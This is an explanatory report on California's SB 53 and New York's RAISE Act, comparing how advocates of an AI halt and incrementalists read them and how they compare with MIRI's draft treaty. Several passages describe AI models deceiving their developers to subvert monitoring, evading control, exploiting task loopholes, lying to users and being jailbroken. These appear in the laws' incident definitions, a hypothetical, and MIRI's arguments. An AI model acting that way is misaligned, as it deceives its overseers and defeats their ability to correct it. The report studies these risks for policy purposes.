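# How advocates of an AI halt and advocates of gradual regulation read the 2025 frontier AI transparency laws

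## The 2025 laws and the two camps

In late 2025, California and New York enacted the first US laws aimed at companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both are transparency laws. They require developers to publish documents on how they manage the risk of catastrophe and to report certain incidents to the state, but they don't restrict what developers can build.

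People who think AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about how valuable laws of this kind are. Some want governments to stop the development of more capable systems, usually by treaty. Others want to start with modest rules and tighten them as evidence comes in. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were the first enacted American laws on frontier models that the two groups could debate.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill than SB 53, in September 2024 and then commissioned an expert report on what the state should do instead. SB 53 drew on that report. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 as a lighter-touch law, with requirements that companies fill in as they work out best practice. Singer was a lead writer of the expert report. The three leaders of the expert group took a similar view in the Office of the Governor of California's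 *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), writing that the law moves the state towards the principle of "trust but verify".

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 assigns duties to developers based on training compute and revenue. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

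Singer and Phillips-Robins report that when the law was signed, outside analysts estimated that only a few models had passed the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, though other major laboratories were likely to cross it soon. The threshold is a rough proxy for danger. The latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below it, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American ones. California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the definitions, but it cannot change them itself.

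Nearly every duty depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
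- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere. It covers loss of control, the scenario that worries halt advocates most. But the statute has no separate category for harm on the scale of human extinction, which falls under the same heading and requires the same paperwork as an incident that kills 51 people.

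The central duty requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its models. The statute calls this document a frontier AI framework, and most people in the field call it a safety framework. It must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the capability levels at which a model could become dangerous, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy a model) and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its overseers. The Legislature did not specify what those approaches must be, so a company may set its danger thresholds high or low.

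SB 53 requires a company to "comply with" its own framework, so a company that violates its framework also violates the law. The company may still change the framework, even to weaken its commitments, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model, before or at release. A smaller frontier developer's report needs little beyond basic product details: the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

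The public report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. For models they use internally, large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts, and this can be property damage of more than $1 billion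 with nobody hurt. Deception is the only category that requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that earlier drafts set a much lower threshold for reporting, and they warn that governments may be less able to deal with future harms if companies share less information.

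SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A commenter on tlevin's online post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to say nothing about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, where silence is legally safest. tlevin answered that the law also requires companies to publish frameworks and risk summaries, so they cannot avoid the subject entirely. That answer holds only if the required documents turn out to be detailed, as tlevin more or less conceded.

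The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk or has violated the act. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Only California's general whistleblower law protects other staff.

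The enacted text of SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, although summaries of the law disagree about the maximum. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers have reporting duties but face no civil penalty under that section. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

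### The RAISE Act as amended

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, reports that legislators introduced the amendment in January 2026 and that by March it had brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". Hochul signed this final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the whole original article, and its definitions of frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident follow SB 53 almost word for word. It also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what the first version had allowed, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

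The main differences that remain are these:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Responsible agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
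| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle safety risks | None |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Agency's power to make rules | Limited to accepting equivalent federal reporting standards | General, including new reporting and publication duties |

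The two laws word their framework requirements slightly differently. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" the ten subjects, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same subjects. Morrison Foerster calls the two requirements identical, and no court has yet had to decide whether the extra words matter.

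The power to make rules probably matters more. New York's office may consider new reporting and publication duties if it finds that they would help safety and transparency, so the state can expand disclosure requirements without another legislative vote. California needs a new bill for any comparable expansion.

New York's Section 1428 creates a register of large frontier developers, though its opening words resemble a licensing rule. The codified text, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, begins by saying that "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must list names, addresses, major owners and contact people. It need not show that a model is safe, and the section contains no step at which the office approves or refuses it. A developer that fails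 to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. Developers also owe a share of the office's running costs.

New York spent the autumn of 2026 preparing for the RAISE Act. Its new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), has opened a portal where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

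### What neither law does

Neither law requires a company to get a licence or any other approval before it trains or releases a model, or to submit its models to the government or an independent laboratory for testing. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties, and the report must disclose how far they were involved, but a company may truthfully report that they were not involved at all. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits for some systems, but legislators removed that provision before the final vote. Neither law caps computing power, capability or risk; 10^26 operations is the threshold at which the duties begin. Neither gives an official the power to order a company to stop training a model or to withdraw one from the market.

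Under either law, a developer could assess a new model, conclude that it posed a serious catastrophic risk, publish an accurate summary of that conclusion and release the model the same day, unless its own framework ruled out the release. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators gave their intent as "to create more transparency" and added that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

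Some testing now happens alongside the New York law, which does not require it. On 10 November 2026, Hochul launched a state research centre at Binghamton University to examine whether AI systems are safe, secure and open to manipulation, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. An Illinois law goes further than the 2025 laws by adding independent audits from the start of 2027.

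The nearest European counterpart is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. It too centres on a safety framework and model reports.

### Halt advocates and incrementalists

A halt is an enforced stop to the development of more capable frontier AI, normally by international agreement, until development can proceed safely. Halt advocates are people and groups whose stated main policy goal is a halt, a treaty establishing one, or a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all strategically relevant activities.

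The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, holds the most uncompromising version of this position. It wants an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. Its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of their largest models for six months. In October 2025 it released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that organises protests and lobbies politicians, wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful systems. ControlAI, based in London, lobbies legislators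 to prevent the development of superintelligence.

Incrementalists want to start with modest rules and institutions and strengthen them as evidence accumulates. They are a more mixed group. Anthropic and OpenAI develop frontier models and are subject to the laws, so they have a financial interest in the positions they take on regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI fits this camp less well, since it has preferred a single national standard to separate state laws. One sarcastic comment under tlevin's post grouped it with Meta and the investment firm a16z as companies that treat any regulation as the end of the industry.

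Encode, an advocacy group that began as a youth movement, and the Secure AI Project, which works on state legislation, were directly involved in the law. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the Senate's analysis of the bill, lists both groups and Economic Security California Action as the bill's "source", the term in Sacramento for outside sponsors. The Institute for Law & AI contributes legal research. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace takes no institutional positions on public policy, so it is included here only because of its authors, including Singer and Phillips-Robins. Support for this approach also extends well to the right of the usual AI safety organisations. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), in which John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for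 a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

Incrementalists can be as alarmed about AI as advocates of a halt. This report counts the Center for AI Safety as incrementalist because it has worked for binding rules short of a halt, yet the group is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Groups that want a ban may also support smaller measures in the meantime. FLI supported SB 1047 and had earlier pressed the EU to bring general-purpose models under its AI Act. ControlAI asks British parliamentarians to back binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which many incrementalists could also support.

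Few incrementalists treat the 2025 laws as sufficient. tlevin called SB 53 "a pretty great step" and hoped that future legislation would build on it. Supporters quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* called it "a critical first step". Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, which at one stage included an audit requirement that legislators later removed. Someone who thinks SB 53 is much too weak, or who is glad it passed, could therefore belong to either camp.

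The laws' most determined opponents belong to neither camp. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order was part of a wider push for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that by late November 2026 the administration's main attempts were still that order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

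## What would count as changing one's mind

Both camps had taken positions on AI regulation before Newsom signed SB 53. Finding out whether the laws changed anyone's mind requires comparing beliefs before and after, and knowing how much a law like SB 53 should change a reasonable person's beliefs.

An update is a change in how probable someone considers a claim, made because of new evidence. PhilPapers' *Updating Principles* describes the simplest case, in which a person's beliefs form a single probability distribution and the person learns that some proposition is true. The most popular rule for revising the rest is Bayesian conditionalization, which sets the new probability of a claim to the probability the person previously gave it on the supposition that the proposition was true.

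After a law passes, groups can appear to have changed their minds when they have only restated old views, changed tactics, or changed their tone. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, so later praise from Anthropic would not show a change of mind. A halt group might lobby for a transparency bill because the vote is close, while still believing that only a treaty would work. A lobbyist who hopes to meet the governor again will thank him for signing the bill.

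A change of tactics sometimes reflects a narrow change of mind. A group that starts working in state capitals because SB 53 passed has probably become more confident that states will pass such laws, but it may not think any better of what the laws achieve.

### Three questions a law's passage might answer

- The sufficiency question: do disclosure duties materially reduce the risk of catastrophe?
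- The feasibility question: can legislators pass binding law on frontier AI at all, and how strong can it be?
- The next-step question: do disclosure laws lead to stronger rules, or take their place?

Until September 2025, one could reasonably doubt that any American state would enact a law on frontier models. The enactment of SB 53 showed that a state could, but the veto of SB 1047 and the loss of SB 53's audit requirement are evidence against the feasibility of strong rules. Someone could reasonably become more confident that states can regulate frontier developers while becoming less confident that they can do it strictly.

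The passage of a disclosure law is weak evidence about whether disclosure will lead to stricter rules or take their place, because people who hold either view expect such a law to pass first. What legislatures do afterwards is much better evidence.

The bill's passage is almost no evidence of whether the law is sufficient. Anyone could read the bill before the vote and judge whether its duties would make a model less likely to escape control, and Newsom's signature added nothing to that judgement. The legislators' approval adds little as expert testimony, because the experts they relied on had already published their report. The useful evidence is what developers disclose and whether they behave differently.

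### How far a law should move anyone

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, use a form of Bayes' rule that works with odds. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. For a claim H and evidence D:

odds of H after D = odds of H before D × (probability of D if H is true ÷ probability of D if H is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 should make a person more confident in H, and a ratio below 1 less confident. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence is irrelevant to H, however dramatic. An incrementalist who points out that SB 53 passed as predicted has supplied only the numerator and still needs the denominator, which is how likely the law was to pass if gradual regulation is going to fail.

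The claim that gradual regulation will be adequate in time depends on all three questions. For it to be true, legislatures must pass laws and then strengthen them, and the strengthened laws must work before AI can cause a catastrophe. The probabilities in this example are invented.

Suppose a disclosure law has a 0.8 chance of passing if the claim is true and a 0.6 chance if it is false. The second figure is high because disclosure costs companies fairly little, so a legislature that will never go further might still require it. If the law passes, the odds that the claim is true are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33. A believer who starts at 20 per cent, or odds of 0.25, moves to odds of 0.33, or 25 per cent. A sceptic who starts at 5 per cent moves to about 6.6 per cent.

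Now suppose the law lets an official block the release of a dangerous model. Such a law might have a 0.4 chance of passing if the claim is true and a 0.05 chance if it is false, because a legislature that will only ever require paperwork would rarely grant that power. The ratio is 8, which moves the believer to about 67 per cent and the sceptic to about 30.

The same assumptions fix what each person should conclude if the bills fail:

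| Event (all figures invented) | Likelihood ratio | Believer, from 20% | Sceptic, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law passes | 1.33 | 25% | 6.6% |
| Disclosure bill fails | 0.5 | 11% | 2.6% |
| Law that can block a release passes | 8 | 67% | 30% |
| Bill that can block a release fails | 0.63 | 14% | 3.2% |

The believer gains five points when the disclosure law passes but would have lost nine if it had failed. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, states the general principle that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. People who thought a modest law would probably pass could therefore learn little when it did.

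On these numbers, a sceptic who barely moves after SB 53 is reasoning correctly, and a shift from 5 to 6.6 per cent would be too small to notice in a press release. The sceptic would need a combined likelihood ratio of 19 to reach even odds, which would take more than ten independent disclosure laws at 1.33 each. The RAISE Act isn't fully independent evidence, because once California had acted, New York was more likely to follow whether or not gradual regulation will be adequate.

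The stronger law leads both people to multiply their odds by eight, but the gap between their probabilities still grows from 15 percentage points to 37. Continued disagreement therefore doesn't prove that either side ignored the evidence.

The result depends heavily on the 0.6, the assumed chance that a disclosure law passes even if regulation is going to fail. An incrementalist could argue that this is too high, because in most such cases the technology industry's opposition would be strong enough to kill even a disclosure bill. If the figure were 0.3, the believer would move to 40 per cent and the sceptic to about 12. Much of the disagreement over what SB 53 proved is about how surprised a pessimist should be that a weak law passed.

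### Why the same law can strengthen opposed views

The believer and the sceptic in the example accept the same likelihood ratio, so they have to move in the same direction. Jern and colleagues show that people can rationally move in opposite directions when a third factor affects what the evidence means. They imagine Alice and Bob glancing at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and seeing that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith has black and concludes the opposite.

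With the AI laws, the third factor could be what a first law does to political pressure. Take a second invented example, about the claim that binding limits on frontier AI will follow within a few years. If early laws build momentum, suppose the chance that a disclosure law passes is 0.9 where limits are coming and 0.5 where they are not. If early laws relieve the pressure on legislators, suppose the chances are 0.3 and 0.8. Two people can agree on all four numbers but disagree about which theory is right. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of the momentum theory gets a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and might move from 50 per cent to 61. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of the relief theory gets a ratio of about 0.47 and might drop from 20 per cent to 10. The same event has made each of them surer of the view they started with, which is called belief polarization.

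A 1991 experiment by Plous, which Jern and colleagues discuss, is a fairly close parallel. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical accounts of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Each group became more confident in its original view of nuclear safety. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have expected breakdowns and cared about containment, while the opponents saw any breakdown as a sign of danger. They claim only that the results can't rule out this explanation.

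They also tested whether people follow the theory. Their 417 participants judged which class of disease a patient had, first from a chart of how common each disease was and then from two contradictory test results. Among those who also had to choose which test was more likely to be right, 43 per cent became more certain when the theory called for it, against 22 per cent in a control condition. People moved in the predicted direction, but more than half of that group did not respond as the theory required. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that rational people can diverge on several issues at once after seeing public information, but that Bayesian reasoning rules out some stronger forms of polarization.

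Bias can produce the same pattern. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read two fabricated studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't, along with criticisms of both. The students rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted. By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour on a scale from −8 to 8, and opponents 1.7 points further against. Lord and colleagues accepted that people may reasonably be harder on surprising evidence. They objected that the students had judged the evidence by their existing belief and then used it to strengthen that belief, a habit they called biased assimilation.

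Later research suggests that this kind of polarization is less common than its fame implies. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three experiments, including one on gun control with 2,122 Americans shortly after the 2016 Orlando shooting. People either moved towards the evidence or did not move, although the design cannot rule out that a few moved away. In an appendix, Guess and Coppock (2020) also repeated the 1979 procedure and got much the same self-reported polarization. They attribute the original conclusion to the lack of a control group. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already concluded that genuine polarization happens, but infrequently.

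Those experiments mostly tested members of the public, whereas people who work full time on AI policy hold their views more deeply. *Confronting Core Issues* is more relevant to them because researchers used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's core political positions. They found polarization only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

What people want to be true also affects whether they change their minds. *The Heart Trumps the Head* found that during the 2016 US presidential election, people took in information more readily when it fitted the outcome they hoped for, whatever they had believed before. A company subject to SB 53 would presumably like light rules to turn out adequate, so its confidence in them should count for somewhat less. A halt group has less reason to want the laws to fail, but its donors may be funding it to argue that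 only a treaty would be enough.

One way to check for bias is to ask what a person would have concluded from the opposite event. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives the example of witch trials that treated both fleeing and staying as proof of guilt. If both outcomes confirm a belief, neither is evidence for it. A halt advocate who would have read the defeat of SB 53 as proof that regulation is hopeless can't also read its passage as proof that regulation is a distraction. An incrementalist who thinks its passage shows that the gradual approach works has to accept that its defeat would have counted against that approach.

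The rule is easy to misapply. A halt advocate can consistently treat both the veto of SB 1047 and the passage of SB 53 as evidence that strong regulation is hard to pass, because a strong bill failed and a weaker one succeeded. Some philosophers also dispute the standard Bayesian requirement behind the rule. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that people can sometimes predict which way their opinions will shift and still be rational.

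### Signs of an update, from strongest to weakest

The best evidence is a person or group saying explicitly what they used to believe, what they believe now, and that the law caused the change. Such a statement is more convincing when it hurts the speaker's own side. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* reports two studies in which political sources were more persuasive when their claims conflicted with their known leaning. An admission by MIRI that SB 53 had made a treaty less necessary would be stronger evidence than more praise from one of the bill's sponsors.

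Even an explicit statement needs checking against something the speaker wrote earlier, because people describe their own changes of mind poorly. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization on capital punishment when they asked people how far their attitudes had changed. But according to Guess and Coppock, repeats of the 1979 study that measured opinions before and after have never found polarization. Organisations probably remember their past positions no more reliably, and they write public statements partly for allies and donors.

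A change in a group's demands is some evidence that it has changed its mind. If a halt group replaced its call for a treaty with a call for licensing, or an incrementalist group began to ask for a halt, it would probably have changed its view of which policies are adequate, though it might only have changed its view of what legislators will accept. A halt group that adds a transparency bill to its demands but still puts a treaty first gives even weaker evidence of a change of mind.

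A change in how a group spends its money or assigns its staff is harder to fake than a press release, but also harder to interpret. Hiring a lobbyist in Albany could mean that the group now believes in state law, or that a donor offered to pay the lobbyist's salary. Budgets also change later than beliefs do, sometimes by a year or more.

Silence is the weakest sign of whether a group has changed its mind. Downey's *Absence of Evidence* explains that an observation counts against a hypothesis when it is less likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative, and the same test applies to silence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group that had changed its mind would announce it 30 per cent of the time, and a group that had not would never do so. Silence would then lower a 20 per cent probability that the group had changed its mind only to about 15 per cent. A disclosure law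 should produce small updates, which groups rarely announce.

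## Whether disclosure can reduce the risk of losing control

MIRI's policy researchers had rejected lightly regulated AI development months before California passed SB 53. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda published in May, Barnett and Scher (2025) described four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and judged how dangerous each would be. They wrote it for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, and it gives the team's view, not that of MIRI as a whole.

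In the scenario they favour, Off Switch and Halt, governments build the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, then use them to impose a halt that could last decades. In the US National Project, the American government races to develop advanced AI and uses it to control AI development worldwide. In Threat of Sabotage, rival powers deter each other from getting too far ahead by threatening to wreck any project that does. Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which private companies develop AI, their executives and boards make the decisions, and governments intervene little.

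Barnett and Scher rated each scenario on four risks, including "bad lock-in," in which a harmful state of affairs, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

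The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, which they say follow mainly from how they describe the scenarios. In rating a halt "Low", they seem to assume that governments would achieve a working one, although they list difficulty of implementation among its drawbacks. The table therefore supports the claim that a working halt would be safer than Light-Touch. Whether campaigning for a halt does more good than improving Light-Touch also depends on how likely the campaign is to succeed.

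Barnett and Scher call the Light-Touch scenario "extremely unsafe". They expect companies to build advanced systems before they can protect them from theft by foreign governments, and they expect competition to leave too little time to deal with unforeseen problems. They also found three ways the scenario might plausibly end well. An American company could gain an overwhelming lead and use it to impose controls on everyone else. Defensive technology could keep up with every new weapon that AI makes possible. Or the United States and China could agree to monitor each other while both advance slowly. They think all three depend on it being fairly easy to give an AI system the goals its developers intend, a task known as alignment.

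Placing SB 53 in the Light-Touch scenario is an inference, but an easy one, because the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) wrote that the bill "takes a very light-touch approach" focused on transparency. The scenario is also broad. Barnett and Scher's options for reducing corporate racing within it include mandatory safety policies, audits and government inspections. Their verdict would therefore apply to much of the stronger regulation that incrementalists hope to pass later, as well as to the 2025 laws.

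### The argument premise by premise

MIRI's case, extended to disclosure laws, goes like this:

1. Superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone.
2. No developer knows how to control such a system, and developers are not on course to find out before someone builds one.
3. Competition pushes each developer to carry on, including those who accept that the danger is real.
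4. Only an enforced international halt would therefore be enough.
5. A law that makes developers publish their plans does not stop any of them, so it leaves the danger in place.

The claim about extinction comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The claims about control, competition and a halt all appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues that MIRI's governance team published in November 2025. The final step, about disclosure, is an inference from the other four. The May agenda predates SB 53, and the main text of the draft treaty does not mention the law.

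Scher and colleagues support the claim about control by describing how AI systems are made. An automated training process, not programmers, sets the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. There are hundreds of billions of these numbers or more, and researchers cannot read a model's goals from them or edit them to change those goals. Developers had also failed at easier tasks. In 2025 users could still talk leading models into giving answers that developers had tried to prevent, and models still exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users.

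Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up to the 2025 frontier in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably reach that frontier in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer superintelligence would take.

Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, because regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries act on far smaller risks. Many people outside MIRI give figures in that range. Scher and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome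 if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

The two camps often seem to miss each other's point because reducing a risk is a different standard from making it acceptable. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent and disclosure laws cut it to 9, the remaining risk would still be intolerable by MIRI's standard. But in a world of 8 billion people, that cut would avoid 80 million expected deaths, and the laws would require only some paperwork. A halt advocate and an incrementalist could accept all these numbers and still disagree. The sufficiency question is only whether disclosure materially reduces the risk, so MIRI's argument answers it only if the reduction is close to zero.

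### What the draft treaty would require

The treaty shows what MIRI's researchers think an adequate rule would contain. In a 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues present it as one way to carry out the prohibition on superintelligence that FLI's October 2025 statement called for. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, each with a veto over the decisions of its technical body.

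The treaty would ban any new training run above 10^24 operations. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to report it beforehand, hand over all the training code, give supervised access to the data, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The technical body could demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour.

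SB 53's duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level at which the treaty would ban training. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The treaty would have prohibited that run, but even one 20 times as large would fall below California's threshold.

Limits on hardware would help enforce the limits on training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to complete 10^22 operations and nearly two years to complete 10^24, so a developer could not easily use a small hidden cluster to break the ban.

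| | SB 53 | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Duties begin above 10^26 operations | Monitoring above 10^22, ban above 10^24 |
| Before a training run | No notice or approval | Advance report and inspectors' written approval |
| Testing by outsiders | Developer decides and discloses how far it happened | Technical body may test permitted models |
| Chips | No duties | Register, inspections and notice of transfers |
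| Research | No limits | Ban on research that advances towards superintelligence |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle safety risks | Protection and asylum |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes |

The ban on research is the part furthest from ordinary regulation, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. They include it because better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Better algorithms also weaken SB 53, though less severely, because models could become steadily more dangerous without reaching its threshold unless the Legislature lowered it.

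The two approaches also intervene at different times. Scher and colleagues want governments to act before training because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Once such a model exists, they argue, governments also have to control its use. Under SB 53, the state learns about a model from a risk summary, a release report or an incident.

If a developer catches a new model deceiving its overseers during ordinary internal use, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, SB 53 gives it 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. Its next steps depend on its own safety framework. Continuing to use the model would break the law if the developer had promised to stop in such a case, but if it had promised only a review, a review would be enough. The developer could also weaken its promise and publish a justification within 30 days, and the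 office could not order it to stop using the model.

The company would not have to report an incident if it saw the deception only in a test designed to provoke it. The office would still receive a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment that followed, normally within three months. The treaty would have barred anyone from training a model of that size.

### If alignment turns out to be tractable

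Many incrementalists would dispute the claim that developers cannot learn to control superintelligence in time. Barnett and Scher say they would change their plans if certain assumptions proved substantially wrong, including their assumption about how difficult alignment is. They also say that nobody knows exactly how difficult it is. Scher and colleagues offer "general intuitions" for their pessimism and leave the full defence to other writers.

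An optimist could accept all of the evidence about misbehaving models that MIRI's researchers cite and still conclude that alignment is an engineering problem that gets solved through use and repair, as with most technologies. Developers found these failures and corrected some of them, and nobody died. MIRI's researchers reply that the harder problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. The two sides make different predictions about how well lessons from weak systems will apply to much stronger ones, and more experience with weak systems may not show which side is right.

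The optimistic plan that Scher and colleagues discuss in most detail is to have AI systems do the alignment research. They say this is a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team and was the goal of a disbanded team at OpenAI. They concede that it might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now. But early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. The early systems would also have to be either trustworthy or controllable enough to do useful work despite having the wrong goals, and Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely.

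SB 53 has some bearing on this plan because a large developer's safety framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its overseers, and a company that hands its safety research to AI takes that risk. Large developers must also review the framework every year, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The law does not require them to explain how automated research would solve alignment, or what they would do if it failed. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that no company had published a detailed plan.

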